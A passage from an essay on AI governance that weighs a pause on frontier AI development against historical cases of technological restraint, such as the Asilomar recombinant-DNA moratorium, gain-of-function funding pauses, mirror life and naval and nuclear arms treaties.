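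Regulators could reduce such losses by aiming more narrowly. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes intervening only in AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and leaving the spread of existing AI alone or even speeding it up. If a slowdown became necessary, it recommends first specifying the point at which automated AI research becomes dangerous, then giving companies that pass it incentives to move resources towards safer work. But officials could run such a scheme only if they could tell risky research from harmless research inside a company, which is Hayek's problem on a smaller scale.

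Crude rules require less knowledge than precise ones. A ban on all large training runs, for example, would be fairly easy to apply, but it would also stop some useful models, perhaps including one that would have helped to design medicines. For a short pause, a crude rule is probably better, because these losses would have less time to accumulate and officials would have little time to learn enough to write a more precise rule.

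### Harms that fall on outsiders

Restrictions on AI development would be unnecessary if developers had to pay for all the damage their mistakes caused. Prices don't ensure that they do, because a price reflects what buyers and sellers want and leaves out anyone else the sale affects. Suppose a company expects to earn $20 billion from a model that has a one in a thousand chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, much more than the gain. But the company can't lose more than it owns. If it is worth $1 trillion, its own expected loss is only $1 billion, so it still has a strong financial reason to build the model.

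A government can partly correct this at home, for example by requiring developers to carry insurance. But it has less reason to protect people in other countries, and it may fear that if it restrains its own companies, it will fall behind a rival that doesn't, depending on what each country stands to gain or lose. This is the basic case for countries to adopt legally binding restraints jointly.

Bostrom's 2019 paper considers the extreme case, and compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and the others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom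 calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which is roughly the present state of affairs. In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves global problems when vital security interests are at stake, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

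An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Physicists could have tried to keep the secret, but others would have rediscovered it, and sooner or later extortionists, fanatics and curious people would have begun destroying cities.

Other vulnerabilities can lead to catastrophe even without fanatics, because states may have strong incentives to strike first with a new weapon, or billions of people may each do slight damage that adds up. Bostrom thinks a race to build superintelligence could create similarly dangerous incentives. The leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it was safe and giving up the lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

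Bostrom thinks it can make sense to hold back particular lines of work, though he believes that stopping technology in general is hardly realistic and would itself be a catastrophe. One example is using lasers to enrich uranium, since slightly cheaper nuclear power would not be worth making bombs easier to build. He also notes that a dangerous technology may at first be so difficult to use that only a few specialists could misuse it. Frontier AI is at a similar stage now, because only a few companies can build it. If the same capabilities could one day run on equipment that anyone can buy, governments would have to watch everyone to control them, so restraint is much easier early on.

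Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true. The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is sceptical of the related claim that small groups are becoming able to do more and more damage with guns, germs or hacking, and has yet to see data showing such a trend. He also worries that unlikely but extreme scenarios are a bad basis for policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. It is fair to ask anyone who wants to put whole populations under surveillance for data on the threat from small groups. The lack of that data does less to weaken the case for restraining frontier developers, because the danger there comes from the incentives of a few large organisations, and we would learn little about it from past attacks by small groups.

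### Ten careful developers

A dangerous technology can get out even when everybody means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which any member can take some step alone. Each member wants to take it only if it would do good overall, but may misjudge whether it would. In 1859, for example, Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, believing that a few could do little harm. Plenty of other people could have done the same and hadn't, but the decision of the most optimistic landowner was enough to damage farmland across the country.

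If each of *N* actors has an independent chance *p* of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If ten AI developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly building a harmful model, the chance that at least one of them builds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The chance falls to 41% with five developers and 19% with two.

Real developers don't make their mistakes independently, since they read much of the same research. If all ten always reached the same verdict, the chance would be only 10%, so the true figure is probably in between. On the other hand, the model leaves out self-interest, and a company with investors to satisfy has an extra reason to go ahead.

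Bostrom and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no central authority. Members of the group should share their evidence and reasoning, and anyone who still wants to act alone should take the others' reluctance as a sign that their own estimate of the benefits is probably too high. This could work among scientists deciding whether to publish something dangerous. It asks a lot of competing companies, because each would have to distrust its own judgement just when acting on it seemed likely to put the company ahead. A binding rule would remove the temptation to act alone.

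The same mathematics applies to an agreement that needs unanimous consent. If ten states must all ratify a good treaty, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 65%. A pause that took effect only after every country had signed might therefore never start.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting without society's consent usually turns out well, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. This is a strong objection for inventions in general, because most mistakes are small and reversible. The 65% applies only to a step that is harmful, and the formula cannot show whether training the next model is such a step. The formula does give developers a reason to make that decision together, whatever they decide.

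### An option that people dismissed

Until recently, even people who feared that AI might kill everyone rarely considered slowing it down. Grace imagines a conversation in which they spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good, godlike AI and give up because it is too hard. They then reject the idea of stopping others from building a dangerous one, because that would mean coordinating many people. She thought this was a double standard, because her colleagues were enthusiastic about the technical problem but dismissed persuading people to wait, which nobody had shown to be harder.

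Grace suspected that part of the blame lay with a bad habit of treating any force that isn't zero as if it were unlimited. People with this habit dismiss a delay because it cannot last forever, or a regulation because it would miss some projects. She thinks economic pressures are weaker than this habit suggests. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. As with the hourglass, nobody was trying to hold penicillin back, but the case shows that a huge potential benefit doesn't always bring quick development.

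She also argued that a short delay could be valuable. One extra year gives the world eight billion person-years, and people would need to use only a tiny part of that time well. Relations between countries might improve in the meantime. Public opinion can shift quickly, as it did in February 2020, when Covid-19 was spreading, so support for a longer delay might grow within the year.

Grace said she could go either way on whether anyone should try to slow AI down soon, and mainly wanted people to think about it. She worked through some simple games, which suggested that racing makes sense only under certain assumptions about how dangerous AI is and how much the winner would gain. She also guessed that convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders of the danger would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence. That now looks optimistic, because the heads of OpenAI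 and Anthropic have both called for slower progress, yet their companies' pauses have been partial or brief. Leaders who agree about the danger apparently still want assurance that their competitors will slow down too.

### Building defences instead

Some people who take these dangers seriously would rather make the world harder to damage than try to hold AI back. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls this approach defensive acceleration. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without putting anyone in charge, such as better air filtration against pandemics and software that a computer can prove secure.

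*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls for broad societal resilience. RAND's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that doesn't depend on keeping those models out of the wrong hands. They also think AI will transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. They say many AI executives overlook this, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the improvement of models.

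Unlike a pause, resilience doesn't have to wait for a treaty. A power company that secures its control systems is safer the same day, whatever China does and whichever model an attacker uses. Local benefits like this made Ostrom hopeful about climate policy. Resilience should work well against cyberattacks, fraud, some biological threats and upheaval at work, but the defences are far behind. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected part of the response to AI, and the gap Pendleton and colleagues describe in American infrastructure suggests this is right.

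Supporters of resilience do not claim that it can meet every threat. Kapoor and colleagues want it at the centre of a portfolio that also includes alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and they grant that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, makes resilience the main approach to catastrophic risks, but it describes what they see as the median outcome, in which the economic effects take decades and people remain in control. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and they warn that drastic interventions would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. But a society cannot recover from a disaster that leaves nobody to rebuild it, so anyone who sees a real chance that AI will not be a normal technology needs another plan for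 that case.

Bostrom sees a similar limit to his own policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. It can buy time, but it cannot solve the problem if protection is much harder to develop than destruction, or if attackers keep the advantage permanently. Buterin, the best-known advocate of decentralised defence, has also accepted that defence may not be enough. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he wrote that if superintelligence might be only a few years away, people would have to slow the dangerous technologies as well as speed up the good ones. He preferred to begin with legal liability. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to impose something like a global pause by cutting the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

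### Who would control the off switch

Many people prefer decentralised defences because they fear whoever would enforce a pause. An authority able to stop any training run in the world could also choose whose runs to allow. Bostrom, who sees strong reasons for global governance, acknowledges that it could create a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or a special interest group captured a world government, that government might never again permit experiments with alternatives. His most extreme illustration is a system in which everyone on earth wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck, at perhaps $140 per person a year. He admits that even building such a system and keeping it on standby might make oppression more likely.

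A pause could also concentrate power in a less dramatic way. Existing models would stay in use, so the companies that owned the best ones would face no newcomers with better models until the pause ended. Fist and colleagues want to avoid any new regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. A commenter on *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, who trusts neither governments nor corporations, would prefer to spread AI training among people across borders and classes.

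The seriousness of the objection depends on what enforcers would have to watch. While training a frontier model takes a hundred thousand chips, they need access to large data centres and chip factories, but not to people's homes. A race could also concentrate power, because a company that got far enough ahead might become more powerful than any inspectorate. People who fear concentrated power therefore have reasons to worry with or without a pause.

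Careful design could make it harder for any one party to misuse controls on AI. In Buterin's scheme, industrial AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies approved every week. The approval would cover either all the chips or none, so nobody could switch off a rival and carry on alone. Bostrom similarly suggests surveillance systems that work only when several independent parties give permission. But stopping all the chips at once would also cut off most of the existing models that people rely on.

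The objection also becomes stronger the longer a pause lasts. As methods improve, developers will need fewer chips to build a model of a given capability, so inspectors will have to check more sites, including smaller ones. A two-year pause might require little more than regular visits to the largest data centres, but a thirty-year pause might require governments to monitor almost anyone who owned a powerful computer.

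## When have scientists, companies or single countries held a technology back?

People have abandoned or postponed many technologies that somebody badly wanted to build. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, describes some examples. Maas also kept a longlist of about 160 possible cases, with admittedly subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well each case applies to advanced AI.

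The examples vary widely, and only some resemble a pause. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries, but only because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The Tokugawa shoguns deliberately restricted firearms in Japan for some 250 years, but they ruled a united and fairly isolated country with no rival army nearby. The physicist Edward Teller had plans for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and nobody built it. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

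Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect, but better than one would expect from rational, self-interested actors and often better than people expected at the time.

The research group AI Impacts looked for a narrower kind of case in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, in which someone had a good chance of gaining a lot from a technology but passed it up because it would harm others. The researchers collected candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then chose promising ones to study. Their list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, has only three investigated cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials. It includes others, such as the genetic engineering of humans, only as plausible cases.

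Geoengineering means deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at about a thousandth of the cost, yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. In a challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. Such trials might have made Covid-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

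AI Impacts attributes much of this restraint to social norms, especially where regulators back them up. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would lose its standing among doctors and might not survive. Regulators also have a personal reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. But norms can collapse quickly. After an influential figure in climate science broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

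### Restraint or a bad product?

Critics of these lists suspect that many of the technologies were just uneconomic, and often mention the electric car. Maas notes that electric cars were as common as petrol cars in America in the 1900s, and attributes their decline to culture, because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine and liked the idea of touring. Critics answer that the batteries were poor. Defenders reply that the two explanations overlap, since people thought of electric cars as women's cars partly because they made short trips and didn't need cranking by hand.

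The critics are probably right about the electric car. From 1912 petrol cars had electric starters, so drivers no longer had to crank the engine by hand, while batteries remained heavy and slow to charge. Even if fashion did matter, nobody decided to hold electric cars back. Maas accepts that people abandoned some of the other technologies because they seemed unworkable, too expensive or redundant.

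AI Impacts sees a similar reason to doubt that its own cases show strong resistance to temptation, and considers it the biggest one. A country might gain hundreds of billions of dollars from a technology while no company or ministry could collect much of the money. Pfizer, for example, might have earned little extra by delivering its vaccine two months sooner.

Maas points to a bias in the other direction. People remember the weapons that states built and the arms control that failed, but a proposal that officials quietly dropped usually gets little mention, if anyone recorded it at all. When historians do find one, they may assume that the technology could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. So the true number of cases could be well above 160, or well below it if the bad products are excluded.

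Neither correction would show how often restraint succeeds, because that also requires counting the attempts that failed, just as Clancy had to count discoveries that only one person made. The lists can still show that restraint is possible and what helped it, which is easier to judge by looking at a few cases in detail.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another, usually inside a bacterium that then copied it. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues were alarmed, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had a method simple enough for many laboratories to use. Worried scientists took the matter to the US National Academy of Sciences,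 whose president asked Berg for advice.

In April 1974 Berg gathered a small group, including James Watson and David Baltimore, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On 26 July they published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the danger. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science.

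The moratorium was narrow, and most of molecular biology carried on as before. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes the two kinds of experiment the moratorium covered: giving bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. Berg's group asked colleagues only to think carefully before using other animal DNA.

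The conference took place at Asilomar in California on 24–27 February 1975. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that individual scientists organised it, whereas states negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into effect a month later. The participants replaced the moratorium with precautions that depended on an experiment's risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few would remain off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. It relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

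The moratorium held for seven months and ended on schedule. The scientists who stopped knew when they would meet and had good reason to expect most of the work to resume. They also belonged to a single profession, where anyone who cheated would have had trouble publishing. Cohen and Boyer themselves signed the letter.

Commercial pressure was only just beginning during the moratorium. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, midway through it, and the patents eventually earned about $255 million. By 1977 several teams were competing to clone the insulin gene, and one at the University of California, San Francisco used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the material and started again. They had breached later rules rather than the moratorium, but the breach suggests that scientists might have found the moratorium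 harder to keep if it had begun three years later.

### Heritable genome editing

Biologists turned CRISPR-Cas9 into a gene-editing tool in 2012. It cuts DNA at a chosen point, which makes it fairly easy to change a gene. A child who develops from an edited embryo can pass the change on to later generations. In March 2015 a group that again included Berg and Baltimore urged scientists not to try making such changes in patients. An international summit in Washington that December concluded that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. Researchers could still edit embryos in the laboratory.

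*Trust in Science*, which appeared before anyone was known to have broken the editing ban, compares these events with the 1970s. In both cases a few colleagues talked informally, published a letter and then called a larger conference. But the editing ban had no end date, and compliance depended on fertility clinics as well as academic biologists.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, broke the scientific consensus against starting pregnancies with edited embryos. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and edited their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. The edits had little medical purpose, because clinics could already wash sperm to prevent a father from passing on the virus. Twin girls were born in the autumn of 2018. The work became public that November, when a journalist discovered the trial's registration. Several American scientists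 had known about the plan, and none had stopped it.

Scientists almost unanimously condemned He Jiankui's embryo-editing experiment. A third child was born in 2019, from a pregnancy that had begun before the scandal. Chinese health rules had forbidden such work since 2003 but carried no serious penalty, so prosecutors charged He Jiankui with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China then made it a crime to implant edited human embryos. In Russia, the biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans for edited babies in 2019, but the health ministry called such work premature.

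The ban survived the breach, probably because other scientists gained nothing by copying He Jiankui. The birth of edited children in China did not put clinics in other countries at a disadvantage, and his prison sentence was a warning to anyone who hoped to become famous the same way. Commercial interest may test the ban again. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive said it had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

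### The pause on gain-of-function research

The controversial kind of gain-of-function research makes a virus deadlier or easier to catch so that scientists can study how a pandemic might arise. In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets. The original virus had killed over half of the few people known to have caught it. In January 2012 the teams' leaders and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such work for 60 days (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*), but the pause lasted a year.

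In 2014 American government laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1. None of these accidents involved deliberately enhanced viruses, but they damaged confidence in the country's best laboratories. On 17 October the U.S. government (2014) stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked everyone else to stop such experiments voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

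Officials expected to have a new policy on gain-of-function research within nine months. An advisory board delivered its recommendations after nineteen months, and the funding pause lasted more than three years, until NIH lifted it on 19 December 2017 with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. By then, 10 of the 21 affected studies had received exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

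Case-by-case review replaced the pause, and the health department, HHS, reviewed three projects. It approved two that the pause had interrupted, and their funding resumed in 2019. It also approved part of the third, but the funding agency chose to pay for safer methods instead.

This pause needed almost no policing because the government declined to fund the research. It also affected work abroad. Proposals from Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who led one of the ferret studies, had been approved but stayed on hold until the pause ended. However, researchers with other funding could carry on, and the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch wanted the government to restrict privately funded research too.

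The argument revived after Covid-19. After a presidential order in May 2025, NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments (Reason, 2025). In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* prohibited federal funding for a much broader group of dangerous experiments, this time with no end date. Stopping privately funded work would still require new legislation. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the categories are so broad that the ban will weaken the country's response to future outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Epstein thinks the ambiguous term "gain-of-function" complicated policy for a decade, since biologists use it for any mutation that gives an organism a new or stronger property.

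### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things are left- or right-handed, like gloves. Proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Immune systems, predators and antibiotics mostly depend on the shape of molecules, so they might fail to stop it, and it could infect people, animals and crops.

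In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* and in a 299-page technical report against building mirror organisms. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had seen such organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds after analysing the danger. Official bodies responded fairly quickly. In March 2026 scientific advisers to the UN secretary-general called the risks extraordinarily high, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium. The American policy of July 2026 covers mirror organisms as well as enhanced viruses, but there is no binding global ban.

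Nobody is known to be building a mirror organism, although the EU, the United States and China have all funded projects, some as recently as 2019. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports expert estimates that building one would take another 10 to 30 years. The restraint has not really been tested, because a scientist who ignored it could not yet succeed. The scientists also gave up little beyond the achievement itself, since a mirror bacterium would have hardly any practical use.

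The intermediate steps are more tempting. Mirror-image molecules last longer in the body because enzymes cannot easily break them down, and one drug for dialysis patients consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. Other biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch, and in 2026 a team at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell that grew and divided for a few generations. Someone could eventually combine the two lines of work to build a mirror-image cell. Scientists agree that nobody should take that last step, but they disagree about how early in the process research should stop. Amodei has suggested that a sufficiently powerful AI model could considerably shorten the time needed to get there, so the technical difficulty may not protect the world for as long as experts expect.

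### How frontier AI compares

| Case | Who could break the restraint | Commercial value at the time | Visibility of a breach | Substitutes | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small but growing number of laboratories | Large, but few people saw it yet | Low until publication | Other experiments; later, weakened bacteria | Seven months |
| Heritable genome editing | Many laboratories and fertility clinics | Small, perhaps growing | Low until a birth | Embryo screening; sperm washing for HIV | Since 2015; first known breach after three years |
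| Gain-of-function funding pause | Federal agencies; others were free to continue | Small | High for federal grants, low elsewhere | Safer methods for some questions | Three years and two months, with exemptions |
| Mirror life | Nobody yet | Almost none for the organism itself | Uncertain | Mirror molecules | Two years so far, untested |

Frontier AI has fewer actors than recombinant DNA or genome editing had. The heads of the leading companies could meet around one table, as Berg and his colleagues did in 1974. But Berg's colleagues could stop an experiment on their own authority, whereas a chief executive answers to investors and perhaps to a government that wants to stay ahead. Maas notes that restraint was often easier when a single institution controlled a technology, but no single institution controls AI.

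Commercial value is where AI compares least favorably with the four cases. When the restraint began in each case, hardly anyone was making money from the forbidden activity. Maas found that long projects were easier to abandon when their payoff was uncertain and they had no profitable uses along the way, and mirror organisms fit that description well. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each model while they develop the next. AI Impacts also expects AI's value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, so the group's main doubt about its own cases suggests that AI would be harder to hold back. In addition, none of the scientists in the four cases expected a rival army to benefit from their delay.

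A large training run is much easier to notice than He's experiment, which took place in a laboratory and a fertility clinic. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a scheme in which governments would gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. Petri dishes could not be controlled this way. But a chip's location does not reveal what it is calculating, and AI Impacts warns that a data centre training a model may look much like one updating a search engine. Inspectors would probably also find research into better training methods much harder to detect than training runs, because it is nearly as easy to hide as biology.

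Substitutes made restraint easier in most of these cases. Virologists whose studies were on hold could spend the money on other research, and biochemists can still make mirror molecules. During an AI pause, existing models could serve most customers, but researchers would have little to do unless they could move to safety work or narrower systems. That could matter a good deal, because thousands of people have built careers on improving these models, whereas the taboo on geoengineering research took hold while few people worked on it.

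One breach could also matter far more for AI than for gene editing. He Jiankui's experiment directly affected three children, and the ban could still work afterwards, whereas a single dangerous AI system might cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint. A mirror bacterium might do the same, but mirror bacteria are still years away and there is almost no commercial demand for them.

A six-month pause on frontier AI would be about as long as the recombinant DNA moratorium. A two- or three-year pause would be about as long as the gain-of-function pause, though that one let nearly half of the affected projects continue. The precedents for a ten-year pause are weaker. Some countries have gone without nuclear power for decades, but they had other ways to generate electricity. The ban on heritable gene editing has lasted more than ten years, and most people have followed it, but some have not.

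## What do treaties between rivals show?

Arms treaties are a closer test of whether a pause could hold than the cases in which scientists postponed risky experiments. Governments negotiating over weapons worry mainly that an enemy will get ahead of them, a risk the scientists did not have to worry about.

Arms control treaties between rivals are rare. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a trade-off. A government accepts a limit only if it can see enough of what its rival is doing to catch cheating, but an inspector who can check a base for forbidden weapons can also see how well the base is defended. Rivals can avoid this problem by limiting only what spies and satellites can watch from outside, or by finding a form of inspection that reveals little else. If they can do neither, they keep arming.

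### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had about nine. That June its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority take over all the dangerous parts of atomic energy, from the uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. Once the authority was working, the United States would destroy its bombs. The authority would run the plants itself, so its inspectors would only have to look for secret ones, which is easier than judging the purpose of a plant run by a country. Under the plan, no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

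The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs before any controls were set up. In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Zaidi and Dafoe blame the Baruch Plan's failure on the growing Cold War, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. In another, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Soviet objection had some merit, because American physicists would still have known how to build a bomb after all the bombs were gone, while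 Soviet physicists would have had to stop before finding out. But Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and might well have refused fairer terms too. A pause on AI could meet the same objection, because it would stop Chinese developers while they were still behind.

### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning bigger battleships than they could comfortably afford. They met in Washington in November 1921 and signed a treaty with France and Italy in February 1922. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It also barred all five countries, with a few exceptions, from starting to build more of these ships for ten years. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended this ban to the end of 1936 and limited smaller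 warships as well.

Neither treaty provided for inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in open yards, and Coe and Vaynman show that governments relied on spies and newspapers to detect them. The British Admiralty expected to learn fairly soon about any battleship under construction. Smaller violations were harder to spot, and Italy built cruisers well over the permitted weight, but no navy could have hidden an extra battleship.

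These treaties are some evidence against the determinist claim that rivals can never jointly delay a technology for as long as ten years if it promises each of them a large and quick advantage. In almost fifteen years, the three biggest navies together started only two new battleships, both British ships that the treaty expressly allowed. But this doesn't refute the claim, because the advantage wasn't quick. A new battleship took several years to finish, so a rival had time to respond.

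The competition moved to whatever the treaties left open. Navies built heavy cruisers, whose total tonnage had no limit until 1930. The American and Japanese navies also turned some unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, and within twenty years the carrier had replaced the battleship as the main weapon at sea. AI companies under a limit on training runs would probably respond similarly, for instance by assigning their best researchers to methods that need less compute.

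Many Japanese officers resented their country's lower ratio. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, which at about 65,000 tons was nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed, and hid the hull behind screens. Better monitoring would not have saved the treaty, because Japan no longer wanted it and left openly.

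The same governments discussed limits on aircraft and armies but never agreed on any. A factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. France insisted on inspectors, while Britain feared they would expose its military weaknesses.

### Nuclear tests and the spread of the bomb

By the early 1960s, fallout from nuclear tests had been found in milk and in children's teeth, and in October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. In August 1963 they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect such explosions from a distance, for example by sampling the air for radioactive particles. Underground tests were hard to distinguish from earthquakes. The Americans wanted seven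 inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviet government offered no more than three, so the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty.

The three countries stopped testing in the atmosphere, though France and China, which had not signed, continued until 1974 and 1980. Fallout declined, but the treaty hardly slowed the development of new warheads. About three quarters of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests took place underground.

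The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was meant to stop the bomb from spreading to more countries. President Kennedy had warned in March 1963 that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. The five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons and made a vague promise to negotiate disarmament. The other members agreed not to build any and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons. Besides the original five, they are India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined, and North Korea, which left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining.

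The treaty only partly explains the low number of nuclear-armed states. Kennedy's estimate may have been too high, and countries such as West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

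The checks on the treaty improved after serious failures. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that each country declares all its nuclear material, and that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure the material and monitor the sites. At first the system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq nearly built a bomb despite inspections, governments gave the inspectors much wider powers. Baker found no major failure under the strongest version of the system.

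Inspectors were necessary because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and no one can tell which it is doing from outside. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that countries accepted inspectors because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the army, so inspectors learn little about either. When West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, they were worried only about secrets in nuclear technology.

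In Iraq, inspections threatened to reveal far more. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while the United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Inspections had first missed a real weapons programme, then failed to convince these officials that it had ended.

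### What is left of the US-Russian limits

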